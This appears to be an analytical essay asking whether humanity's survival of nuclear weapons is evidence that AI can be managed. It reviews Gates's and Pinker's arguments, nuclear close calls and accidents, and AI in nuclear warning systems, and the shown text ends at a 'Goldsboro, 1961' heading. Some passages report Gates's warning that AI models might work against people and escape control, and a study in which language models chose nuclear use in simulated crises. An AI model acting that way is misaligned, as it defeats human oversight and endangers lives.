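# Surviving nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies as evidence that AI can be managed

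## The argument from survival and its premises

The argument from survival is that people can manage advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because they have survived other dangerous technologies. Nuclear weapons are the usual example. Some versions add dangerous pathogens and hazardous industry, and a well-known version by Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates relied mainly on cars and computers.

A nuclear weapon draws its energy from reactions in the nuclei of atoms, and a single one can destroy a city. Physicists discovered fission, the splitting of the nucleus, in 1938. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945 and dropped one each on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in Japan that August. No country has used one in war since. Nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not officially confirm having them. In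 *The Future of Progress*, a chapter of *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2018) put the world's stock at more than 10,000 weapons after a cut of 85 per cent, which implies a Cold War peak of roughly 67,000 or more.

The argument has four premises:

1. Some earlier technologies could have destroyed humanity.
2. They did not.
3. Deliberate management is the main reason they did not.
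4. AI resembles those technologies in the respects that made management work.

These premises support the conclusion that institutions will manage AI too. The argument is an induction from a handful of cases, so even if the premises are true, the conclusion is likely at best.

Nobody disputes that humanity survived, but its survival is weaker evidence than it looks because only people in surviving worlds can examine the record. The argument depends mainly on its premise about management. To call a technology manageable is to claim that institutions can keep its risk low by deliberate effort, which is different from claiming that nothing terrible has happened yet. A town below an old dam may have stayed safe for eighty years because of good inspections or because of light rain, and the townspeople can't tell which from the fact that their houses are still standing. For nuclear weapons, the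 rival explanations include fear of retaliation (which some people would count as a kind of management), the difficulty of making bomb material, the possibility that even a full nuclear war would have left survivors, and luck.

A close call is an event that could have led to nuclear detonation or war if one or a few more things had gone differently. Close calls don't settle by themselves whether survival is evidence of successful management, because the same event can be cited for either view. Someone who believes in management can point to the person or device that prevented disaster, while a sceptic can point to how little else stood in the way.

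How much the argument must assume also depends on its conclusion. The strong conclusion is that institutions will manage AI, and the modest one is that catastrophe is not inevitable and institutions can learn. The modest conclusion needs far less. If management was even partly responsible for avoiding nuclear war, then effort can make a difference, and eight decades without a nuclear war are enough to refute the claim that such a technology must ruin its makers quickly, though not the claim that it will ruin them eventually. The strong conclusion needs all four premises, and it also needs the earlier success to have been reliable, because a society that fails once against a threat that could kill every human gets no second attempt.

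### Gates in 2023 and Pinker in 2018

Gates (2023) drew the strong conclusion, or something close to it, in *The risks of AI are real but manageable*. In his view, the strongest ground for confidence was that people had already managed such risks in the past. His opening questions ranged from lost jobs and election interference to a future AI that decides it doesn't need humans. He gave them all the same answer, that earlier innovations had also created new threats and people had brought them under control.

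Gates's examples are much milder than the last of those questions. He pointed out that after the first car crash, people did not ban cars but adopted speed limits, safety standards, licensing and drunk-driving laws. He also cited personal computers, the internet and, for schools, the pocket calculator. None of these could have killed everyone, so none fits the premise that the earlier technology could have destroyed humanity. They do support the view that societies write decent rules after things start going wrong. That is useful to know about deepfakes or exam cheating, but much less comforting about a danger whose first accident might kill everyone.

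Gates partly conceded this. Further down, he set aside AI that can learn any subject or task, and left society to deal later with the question of a "super AI" that has its own goals. His opening reassurance was broad enough to cover an AI that turns on humanity, but he argued only about risks that were already present or soon would be.

In his one sentence on the history of nuclear weapons, Gates wrote that, for all its faults, the nonproliferation regime (the treaties and inspections that aim to stop more countries from getting the bomb) "has prevented the all-out nuclear war that my generation was so afraid of". He then suggested that governments consider a global AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes around the world. He gave no argument that the regime prevented this war, and the claim needs one, because the war his generation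 feared was between the United States and the Soviet Union, which both already had the bomb. Keeping it from other countries probably removed some ways for a war to start, but it seems unlikely to be the main reason the two rivals never used their weapons against each other. The journalist Eleanor Pringle (2023) still put the nuclear comparison in her headline, *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons*, and a reader of the coverage could easily miss how much of Gates's case rested on cars.

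Pinker had made the nuclear case more fully five years earlier. In a 2018 newspaper essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, he noted that the world had survived Stalin and Mao having nuclear weapons, come through brinkmanship, dealt with atmospheric nuclear testing and cut its nuclear arsenals by 85 per cent. In the book chapter he added that testing had ceased everywhere except North Korea, that proliferation had frozen, and that nuclear terrorism had never happened despite forty years of expert predictions. He acknowledged that his argument was inductive, writing that his optimism depends only on the possibility that "what has already happened will continue to happen".

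For nuclear weapons, this is the modest conclusion, which doesn't require the years since 1945 to have been safe. Pinker put nuclear war, along with climate change, among the threats that are "real and nowhere near being solved", but insisted that "unsolved does not mean unsolvable". The remaining tasks he listed were strengthening international institutions, taking nuclear forces off alert, making deterrence steadier and making verified cuts to arsenals, eventually to zero.

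Pinker dismissed annihilation by AI without appealing to humanity's survival of nuclear weapons. He thought the fear confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate, which evolution combined in humans but designers need not combine in AI. He also thought it absurd that people clever enough to build an all-powerful system would give it control of the world without testing it, or that such a brilliant system would wreck everything through an elementary misunderstanding. The survival record is not evidence for or against these arguments.

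Pinker compared the AI scare to the Y2K bug, the worry that computers that stored years as two digits would fail at the start of 2000. The world spent about a hundred billion dollars on repairs, almost nothing broke, and the programmers took the credit. Pinker likened them to a salesman who credits his elephant repellent for the absence of elephants. He could mock them because many countries and small businesses that had done nothing to prepare were fine too. People who credit treaties and careful institutions with preventing nuclear war are in the same position as the programmers, except that there is no unprepared second world to check against. Those precautions may have worked, but the absence of nuclear war is not enough to show it.

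### What Gates changed in 2026

On 26 August 2026 Gates published a new essay of nearly 6,000 words, "The turbulent AI era is here. The choices we make now are critical." He no longer expressed the confidence he had in 2023, and he saw no plan for the transition and no sign that leaders were confronting it adequately. In 2023 he had opposed a pause in AI development, arguing that criminals would not pause. CNN's Chris Isidore reported in *Bill Gates proposes major limits on AI development* that Gates would now "likely support" a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, though he did not expect anyone to produce one.

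Gates gave two reasons for speaking up when he did, in a New York Times interview that also ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). The first was that AI had recently progressed much faster than he expected. He was shocked by Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, which he judged to be in a meaningful sense better than he is at the subject he knows best. The second was that the industry had ignored its own warning signs. He told GeekWire that people in AI used to name the points at which they would stop and think: easier bioweapons, easier cyberattacks, machines that people come to depend on emotionally, mass job losses, and AI that slips out of human control. He said the industry is now "crossing every single one of those thresholds".

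This is Gates's impression, and although he is unusually well placed to judge, he did not give evidence for each threshold. But it bears directly on the argument from survival, because ignoring a threshold is a failure to manage the technology, whereas speed only makes management harder. Gates made the same complaint about the American government's testing programme, under which companies voluntarily submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. "The whole thing seems so empty to me," he said, and he wanted to know what level of danger the testers were looking for and what would happen if they found it.

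Gates's most quotable lines about AI being unprecedented are about jobs. He told the Times that the AI era is "utterly, absolutely, completely, totally different" in reply to the claim that AI, like past technologies, will create more jobs than it eliminates. In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged text of the essay, he wrote in general terms that "analogies to the effects of past innovations are misleading", but the analogy he then criticized was the American shift from farm work to office work. He argued that this shift took generations and created work that needed human thinking, whereas AI can do the thinking itself.

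Gates wrote less about loss of control. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) lists three main risks from his essay: vanishing jobs, emboldened criminals and stunted child development. Loss of control is not one of them, but comes up alongside the harm that criminals might do. Gates wrote that AI systems already occasionally act in ways their designers did not intend, and warned, in a passage that Isidore quoted, that stronger models might start working against people and escape their control. He told GeekWire that he used to think of this as a problem for "many years from now" but was no longer convinced. He cited a podcast interview in which Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, said that developers understand less of what happens inside their systems as those systems become more capable. In the interview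 for Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, Gates counted control among the risks now "flashing either yellow or red".

On the question of control, Gates revised his view of the timing, largely because experts he respects are worried, but he did not argue that the nuclear precedent fails. In the extracts that an Italian newspaper ran as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), he proposed a new international organisation with elements of nuclear weapons inspection, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer, while warning that it would be unlike any institution people have built before. Using the nuclear record to help design an institution assumes only that institutions can learn, and he no longer seems to expect them to learn in time.

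Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told ABC News that Gates was right about the problems with AI but wrong about parts of the solution (Hutchinson, 2026, *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*). He thought existing American agencies could manage AI with better policies, without new institutions, and he worried that rivals might overtake a country that taxes AI to slow it down. He did not think it was too late to act, but said it might well be in three years.

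### Drawing lessons from the bomb

Most scholars who compare AI with nuclear technology do so to recommend how to handle AI, not to prove that it will turn out fine. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history or strategy to make recommendations about AI, and sorts them by the problem they address. Some study the years around the first bomb, when scientists and governments had to decide what to do about a technology that barely existed. Others look at rivalry between great powers, at international agencies and agreements, or at safety regulation within one country, using models such as nuclear liability law and the reporting of accidents and near misses.

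Hatz found that these authors put the comparison to three uses:

- It supplies concepts. One group of authors reworked mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter each other from seizing dominance through AI by threatening the infrastructure it runs on.
- It supplies warnings. The Baruch Plan, an early American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body, failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. An AI treaty that freezes one country's lead could expect the same reception.
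- It makes bold proposals respectable. The physicist Niels Bohr took the idea of international control to Churchill and Roosevelt, so a similar idea for AI is at least not unheard of.

None of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike or nuclear management to have worked. The Baruch Plan, for example, is instructive because it failed. A proof of safety is much more demanding because it requires that management was the main cause of survival and that AI is similar in whatever respects mattered.

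A finding that helps one project can even hurt the other. Suppose inspections on the nuclear model turn out to be unworkable for AI because software is so much harder to monitor than uranium. That would be useful to someone designing an AI treaty, and Hatz counts such findings among the benefits of the comparison. But it would weaken the argument that AI is safe because the bomb was manageable, since one of the methods that may have kept the bomb in check would have no counterpart for AI. Critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear weapons can therefore seriously weaken the argument from survival without refuting most of this literature.

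Some scholars in Hatz's review also pointed out that there is only one nuclear history, with no record of what would have happened otherwise. This is a reason for care in drawing lessons from that history, but it is a much bigger problem for anyone offering it as proof, because the claim that management saved the world is a claim about what would have happened without it. The size of the literature doesn't support that claim either. Hatz included only works that used the nuclear case to advise on AI, so the 43 works show how scholars use the comparison but are little evidence of how many of them think management prevented a nuclear war.

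## False alarms and crises that could have started a nuclear war

Close calls are the best available evidence on whether management prevented a nuclear war, because they show which safeguards worked under pressure. Some were false alarms, warnings of attack caused by a fault, an error or a misread harmless event. Others were military encounters in which a fairly junior officer had access to a nuclear weapon.

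### From sensor to launch order

A country that waits for enemy warheads to land may lose the missiles it meant to retaliate with. Both superpowers therefore prepared to launch on warning, which means firing while the attack is still in the air. The plan depends on a chain of five links, each with its own check:

1. Detection: satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars pick up the missiles some minutes later. The check is the use of two kinds of sensor, since whatever fools one is unlikely to fool the other.
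2. Assessment: duty officers decide whether the signal is real. They have rules about how much evidence they need, and they have their own judgement.
3. Warning: officers alert senior commanders and advisers, who can ask for confirmation before they wake the head of state.
4. Decision: the leader has a few minutes. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, including the time to verify the attack. The check is the leader's reluctance, and whatever else the leader knows about the rival's intentions.
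5. Order: codes and rules that require two people to act together are meant to stop anyone from launching alone.

Central control over nuclear launches was weaker at sea. Andrew Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, notes that because a war might cut off communications, American and Soviet submarine commanders could physically launch without a code from their capitals if two sailors turned their keys together. On land, the Soviet Union kept tight control from the start. According to Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, this was at first because the weapons came as components that only specialist crews could assemble.

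A false alarm can also set off a reaction on the other side. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group, describes how one country might raise its readiness while it checks a warning. Its rival would notice and could raise its own readiness, which would make the original warning look more believable.

Experts disagree about how close these incidents came to nuclear war. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams et al., 2014), a study of thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002 for the British think tank Chatham House, concluded that the world had been lucky and that individuals had several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, argues that no incident since the Second World War came close to nuclear war. The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, makes an exception for the Cuban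 missile crisis but thinks there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since.

Part of the disagreement over how close these cases came to nuclear war is about what "close" means. One can measure it by how flimsy the check that happened to work was, or by how many other checks remained behind it. Most of these cases look terrifying on the first measure and much less so on the second.

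### The Cuban missile crisis, October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. Bennett counts twelve incidents during the crisis that could have led to unintended or unauthorised nuclear use. Three of the worst happened on or around 27 October.

The first involved B-59, one of four Soviet submarines that had sailed towards Cuba with nuclear torpedoes aboard. According to Lewis and colleagues, the commanders could fire these without Moscow's permission if depth charges broke the hull or if they were attacked on the surface. On three of the boats, the captain and the political officer had to agree to fire, while B-59 required the agreement of three senior officers. American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the submarine up. Washington had told the Soviet government it would do this, but nobody had told the submarine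 crews, and B-59 could not receive all its radio messages because its antennas were damaged. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought a war might already have started. "We will die, but we will sink them all," he said, and he ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, whose consent he needed, persuaded him to surface and wait for instructions from Moscow.

It is hard to tell how close Savitsky came to firing. His words come only from Vadim Orlov's recollections, published forty years later. Bennett writes that Arkhipov was reportedly the only one of the three officers to object at first, though Orlov also credited a political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, with helping to calm the captain. An order to prepare a torpedo also doesn't prove that a captain meant to fire it. The captain of B-130, another of the four boats, readied torpedoes mainly for show because he feared that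 his political officer would report any reluctance.

A nuclear war would have required Savitsky to win over Arkhipov and fire, and the Americans to respond with nuclear weapons. Bennett doubts that anyone can put odds on these steps. One dissenter among three officers might suggest odds of one in three, or Arkhipov might usually have won such arguments. But even on a sceptical reading, most of the safeguards were missing. The officers had no second sensor to consult and no adviser to telephone, and Kennedy, who was trying to manage the crisis, did not know that the submarine had a nuclear weapon.

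On 27 October an American U-2 spy plane strayed over the Soviet Union. Its pilot, Charles Maultsby, had flown to the North Pole to collect radioactive air from a Soviet nuclear test, and the northern lights made it hard for him to navigate by the stars. An unidentified voice on his radio gave him headings that would have taken him deeper into Soviet territory. He realized where he was when his radio picked up Russian music. Soviet fighters chased him for 300 miles until they had to refuel. Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided out of Soviet airspace. The United States had sent two F-102 fighters to escort him home, and because of the crisis they carried nuclear air-to-air missiles instead of conventional ones. Lewis and colleagues quote the journalist Michael Dobbs, who found that an F-102 pilot could fire one on his own by pushing a few buttons.

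The incident ended because the Soviet fighters ran low on fuel and the American pilot recognised the music, not because a safeguard worked. For war to start, the two groups of fighters would have had to meet and someone shoot, or Soviet commanders would have had to mistake the plane for the start of an attack. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that the plane could easily have passed for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step". He had good reason to make the Americans feel responsible, so his letter is poor evidence of how near Moscow came to that step. The F-102s carried nuclear missiles, which is better evidence of danger.

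The same day, a Soviet crew shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers on the island gave the order without Moscow's approval. American plans called for an air strike on the missile site in response, but Kennedy held it back. A strike would have killed Soviet soldiers, and British military chiefs had heard that the Americans were planning to invade Cuba within two days. The invaders would have met Soviet troops with short-range nuclear weapons. Kennedy's restraint was the safeguard here, and he had hours to think, unlike a leader facing a missile warning.

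Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, had a telephone signal for warning them of an imminent Soviet attack. In November, after his arrest, both countries' intelligence officers in Moscow received the signal. The British officer, Gervase Cowell, guessed that the Soviets had caught Penkovsky. He told nobody, which was against his instructions. Lewis and colleagues rightly present this as good individual judgement, and it helped. But following the rules also turned out to be safe in this case, as the American officer passed the warning up and his superiors made further checks and did not start a war.

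### The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 a Soviet nuclear attack appeared on the screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Someone had left a training tape in the live warning system. NORAD's staff checked the early-warning radars, which had detected no missiles, and recognised the alarm as false. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter asking what kind of mechanism "allows a possibility of such incidents".

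The second alarm came less than seven months later. According to Lewis and colleagues, General William Odom telephoned Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 02:26 on 3 June 1980 and told him that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. He then rang back to confirm the attack and correct the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that no other warning system had detected any missiles. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes that accounts differ on some details. A single faulty computer chip caused the alarm. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, it made the displays show random numbers of attacking missiles.

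Both faults were in the computers that passed sensor data to the staff, and both times officers found the error by checking what the sensors had recorded. These are the clearest successes for management among the close calls. Engineers had built separate sources of information, and the staff used them before anyone asked Carter for a decision. A war could have started only if the staff had skipped that check or the sensor data had contained the same error, and Carter had then ordered a launch within minutes, when no military confrontation was under way.

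The sceptics have a strong case here, but there are two reasons not to be too reassured. Repairing the cause of the first alarm did not prevent the second, because a different part failed. Both alarms also came outside a crisis, and no known false alarm on this scale has come during a crisis like that of October 1962. Bennett thinks that false alarms outside a crisis are unlikely to lead to nuclear use, but that they reveal faults that would be much more dangerous during one. In a crisis, commanders raise alert levels and relax some safeguards, leaders have less time, and everyone is more ready to believe the worst.

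### Petrov and the five missiles, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering a supervisor's shift at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet Union's warning satellites. The system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Protocol required him to pass the warning up at once, because Soviet leaders would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. Petrov reported a false alarm instead. He reasoned that a real first strike would surely involve more than five missiles, and the system could not pick out the missiles' exhaust trails.

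Petrov was right. PBS explains that Soviet satellites, unlike American ones, watched the edge of the Earth to keep natural phenomena from looking like launches. Petrov later said sunlight might have caused the false alarm, because the ground could act like a mirror at certain angles and in certain weather.

Petrov's report could not have launched anything by itself. According to Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022), which also examines Able Archer and the Norwegian rocket, an alarm from Petrov could have led to a "preliminary command", which would have made the launch system ready to receive an order. Someone at the top would still have had to give that order. Lewis and colleagues accept that an officer above Petrov might have reached the same conclusion he did.

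The timing is harder for a sceptic to dismiss, because it took another 15 to 20 minutes to become clear that Petrov was right, longer than his leaders would have had to decide. If he had passed the warning on, Yuri Andropov, who was seriously ill, might have had to decide whether to retaliate before anyone knew it was false. Relations with Washington were very bad, and earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. Andropov would very probably have waited rather than start a nuclear war over five missiles, but nobody can check this.

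It is also unclear how much credit the Soviet system deserves for what Petrov did. It put a trained officer in a post where he could judge the signal, and he knew from experience that the satellites were unreliable. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet general who worked on nuclear command, described such false alarms as frequent. But protocol required Petrov to pass the warning on, and Chatham House thinks he probably decided without being aware of making a choice. Another officer on that shift could have had different instincts.

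### Able Archer, November 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet intelligence was already running a large operation, RYAN, to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, and Soviet planners worried that such an attack might be disguised as an exercise. American Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in Europe. Able Archer used new procedures for nuclear release, and some participants referred to bomber flights as nuclear "strikes". An earlier exercise that autumn had flown 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

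Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe raised their alert level in response, and there are signs that the chief of the General Staff moved to a wartime bunker. Moscow also wrongly told its intelligence officers in London by cable that American bases had gone on alert.

Whether Soviet leaders feared an attack is still in dispute. Western analysts wrote in a 1984 intelligence estimate that they did not, while staff at the British Ministry of Defence later described the reaction to the exercise as unprecedented. General Andrian Danilevich, who worked at the General Staff at the time, said there had never been a "war scare" there. Lewis and colleagues mention that Soviet intelligence officers may have held back information that would have made an attack look more likely, which would reconcile his account with the alerts. They also found that Soviet archives had released nothing on how the top leadership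 reacted. On this evidence, it seems likely that some officers feared an attack but unlikely that the leadership was about to strike first.

Western officials showed some deliberate caution. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, worried about how Moscow would see such a realistic drill. Lewis and colleagues report that the planners therefore dropped Reagan's part in it, although historians disagree about whether he was ever meant to take part. A former CIA chief historian credited Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer working for Britain, who told the West how alarmed Moscow was. It is doubtful that his warning stopped a war that week, because NATO completed the exercise. His information probably mattered more afterwards, when it helped convince Reagan that the Soviet fear was real. For a nuclear war to start, Soviet leaders would have had to decide that an attack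 was certain and strike first, and there is no evidence that they considered doing so.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995 scientists in Norway launched a large research rocket, a Black Brant XII, to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators it looked much like a missile from an American Trident submarine. Norway had notified neighbouring countries in writing a month earlier that it would launch between 15 January and 10 February, but the notice apparently never reached the radar station. A single missile made little sense as a full attack, but it might have been meant to blind Russian sensors with an electromagnetic pulse before the main strike.

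President Boris Yeltsin received the warning and his nuclear briefcase within minutes. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* calls this the only known activation of such a briefcase in response to a possible attack. Yeltsin and General Mikhail Kolesnikov followed the rocket's path by telephone until they could tell it would land outside Russia. It fell into the sea 24 minutes after launch.

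The alert went further up the chain of command than any other case here, reaching the person who could order a launch. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* collects expert statements on it. One is by the risk researcher Seth Baum, who sees the alert as a sign of continuing danger because it came at a time of relative calm. The calm can equally be a reason to think the danger was small, because Yeltsin had little cause to expect an American attack. The briefcase may also have been less alarming than it sounds. Smithsonian Magazine describes it as holding launch codes, but Bennett cites reports that the Soviet version contained only communications equipment. If so, opening it was more like starting a conference call than arming a missile. For a launch to happen, Yeltsin would have had to order one in response to a single rocket whose path his own radars were tracking correctly.

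### A coup and two border crises

Some close calls came from political crises rather than sensors. In August 1991 the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev took his nuclear briefcase for about three days. Two men involved in the coup held the other two briefcases, and one of them, the defence minister, raised the readiness of the armed forces. The commanders of the nuclear forces disagreed about whether to support the coup, but Yarynich recalled that the military understood the danger and did everything to keep the situation stable.

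In 1999 Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil, in Kashmir. President Clinton told Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, that the Pakistani army was preparing its nuclear arsenal. Sharif later said he had known nothing about it and blamed General Pervez Musharraf. Musharraf had overthrown him by then, so Sharif had a motive to say this. American mediation ended that crisis and helped end another in 2001 and 2002, when India and Pakistan kept a million soldiers at high readiness for ten months. These cases are a reason not to read too much into the better-known ones. As Bennett explains, the list is mostly American because the United States has declassified the most, and the least is known about countries with fewer sensors and often less time to decide.

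### Which checks count as management

What matters for manageability is whether anyone had planned for the check that worked in each case.

| Case | What stopped it | Planned? |
|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | A rule requiring three officers to agree, and Arkhipov's persuasion | Partly |
| U-2 over the Soviet Union, 1962 | Shortage of fuel, and a pilot who recognised Russian music | No |
| U-2 over Cuba, 1962 | Kennedy's decision not to retaliate | Partly |
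| Training tape, 1979 | Separate sensors | Yes |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | Separate sensors | Yes |
| Petrov, 1983 | One officer's judgement | Partly |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Probably Soviet leaders' doubt that an attack was coming | Mostly not |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Accurate tracking, and calm relations | Partly |

Redundant sensors are fairly clear evidence that dangerous technology can be managed. People paid for them because they expected single systems to fail, and the sensors worked as intended. Procedures are evidence too, although B-59 is an awkward example. If Savitsky had commanded one of the other three submarines, he would have needed only the political officer's agreement to fire its nuclear torpedo, with no third officer to refuse.

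The two readings differ most on individual judgement. Lewis and colleagues treat it as a sign of luck, since an institution can hardly take credit for people who ignored its instructions. They also doubt that caution will win every time and in every country. A defender of management can reply that armed forces choose and train officers for such posts, and rely on their judgement as one of the checks. Both arguments have some merit. The training deserves credit for officers being able to doubt a signal, but much less for a particular officer's decision to doubt it, especially where that decision went against the written rule.

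Political context was perhaps the most important check, though it was only partly planned. To take the false alarms for real attacks, Carter in 1980 and Yeltsin in 1995 would have had to believe that a rival had chosen a quiet day to risk its own destruction. Fear of retaliation and ordinary diplomacy both made that hard to believe. Governments can try to keep relations calm, and the hotline between Washington and Moscow was meant to help, but engineers cannot test good relations as they can test a safety device.

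The record supports a limited claim about management. Institutions dealt well with technical errors in quiet times, but they did worse when frightened officers had weapons under their own control. In the most dangerous case, the outcome depended on an argument inside a submarine. *The unbearable lightness of luck* warns that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is dangerous in itself. People can become overconfident when they don't examine why a crisis ended safely. These case histories alone can't show how much luck was involved overall, which is a question of probability.

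### AI in warning and decision systems

Governments have so far set their clearest limit on AI at the decision to launch nuclear weapons. An American defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and in late 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. AI Frontiers expects this limit to last, mainly because political leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. Published requests are weak evidence about secret programmes, but the argument about leaders' motives is plausible.

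An essay in AI Frontiers argues that even with humans making the final decision, AI is already raising the risk of nuclear war, partly by leaving them less time. Hypersonic glide weapons use AI-assisted guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so a country detects them later. Its leaders may then have less than ten minutes to decide, whereas Petrov's superiors needed 15 to 20 minutes to learn that he was right. The essay also warns of deception, noting that fabricated images have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers.

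AI could improve detection. A program that had learned what reflected sunlight looks like to a satellite might have dismissed Petrov's alarm in seconds. But AI could also remove the check that worked in 1979 and 1980, when officers compared a faulty computer's warnings with data from separate sensors. If one AI model combined the satellite and radar data and gave the officers only its conclusion, a single error could affect everything they saw. They might also find it harder to disagree, because an officer whose system had been right for ten years would have less reason to doubt it than Petrov, who knew his was unreliable.

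AI could also influence nuclear decisions through the advice leaders receive. An AI Frontiers essay cites a King's College London study in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, chose to use nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. The essay considers such results irrelevant because no leader would blindly follow a machine's advice. But leaders choose among options that their staff may have used AI to prepare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) lists automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine over their own judgement, among the main risks even if AI turns out to be a fairly normal technology.

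A human in the loop is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Brzezinski was in the loop in 1980, and he was a minute from telling the president that 2,200 missiles were coming. He was able to stop because someone had compared the warning with other systems and reached him in time. The Federation of American Scientists recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people actually use the software for "nuclear-adjacent systems", a term broad enough to cover tools that inform a launch decision without making it. Such tests could catch a faulty model before officers come to rely on it, but they would not restore the decision time lost to faster weapons. To restore it, governments would have to limit the weapons themselves or give up the option of launching on warning.

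## Nuclear weapon accidents and the devices meant to prevent them

The close calls described so far were dangerous because someone might have decided to fire. A nuclear weapon could also go off by accident, if a bomber crashed or a missile silo caught fire. No accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion, although American bombs have fallen out of aircraft, burned for hours and sunk to the bottom of the sea. Some of the engineers responsible for weapon safety spent years arguing that this record was much weaker evidence of good management than their superiors thought.

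### The always/never dilemma

A country with nuclear weapons wants them to go off every time it gives the order and never at any other time. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Jason Weaver, an engineer at the American weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, traces the name for this problem, "always/never", to the political scientist Peter Feaver. Weaver explains that any part added to stop a bomb from firing by accident can itself break, which could leave the bomb useless when it is needed.

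The armed services therefore tended to see safety devices as threats to readiness. In the late 1950s Sandia wanted missile warheads to have switches that would close only under the conditions of a real flight, and the Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable. In 1959 General Thomas Power, who commanded the nuclear bombers, asked for a "point of balance" between safety and "weapon reliability and quick reaction time". In the 1980s safety experts wanted a less sensitive explosive in the W-88, a warhead for submarine missiles. According to Burr (2014), the Navy overruled them because the less sensitive explosive was heavier and would have reduced either the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry.

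The need to keep weapons ready also led to a design change that made accidents more worrying. In early bombs, crews kept the fissile material in a separate capsule and inserted it shortly before use. Without the capsule, a crash could set off the bomb's conventional explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the United States introduced sealed-pit weapons, with the fissile material built in. Bombers could now fly around the clock with weapons ready to use, but the safety of those weapons depended on switches.

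The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor", and an officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Engineers were less confident. *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (National Security Archive, 2014) describes a 1959 Sandia study, apparently drafted by the physicist Carl Carlson, which concluded that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". Carlson also worried that an accidental explosion "might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war".

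### What the official count covers

The Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints the department's summaries and its definition of an accident, which covers losing, jettisoning or burning a weapon, setting off its conventional explosive, and releasing radioactive material.

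The total depends on who is counting and how. The department listed 17 accidents in 1968 and 27 by 1977. Maggelet and Oskins (2014) point out in *How Many Broken Arrows?* that the list of 32 still omits four failed launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island, in the Pacific, in 1962. ("Broken Arrow" is the military's term for a serious accident with a nuclear weapon.) The number is far larger if lesser mishaps are included. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968.

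But most of the 32 accidents probably came nowhere near a nuclear explosion. Going by the department's descriptions, at most half involved a weapon with its nuclear material in place, and none of the ten before 1958 did.

Much less is publicly known about accidents in other countries. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Broken Arrow Accidents* (2016) mentions that the Soviet Union also had a number of nuclear accidents, but there is no reliable count of them and little evidence of how serious they were. A nuclear explosion is hard to hide, so it is fairly safe to say that none of these accidents caused one. However, other countries' weapons may not have had the same protections as American ones.

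### Goldsboro, 1961

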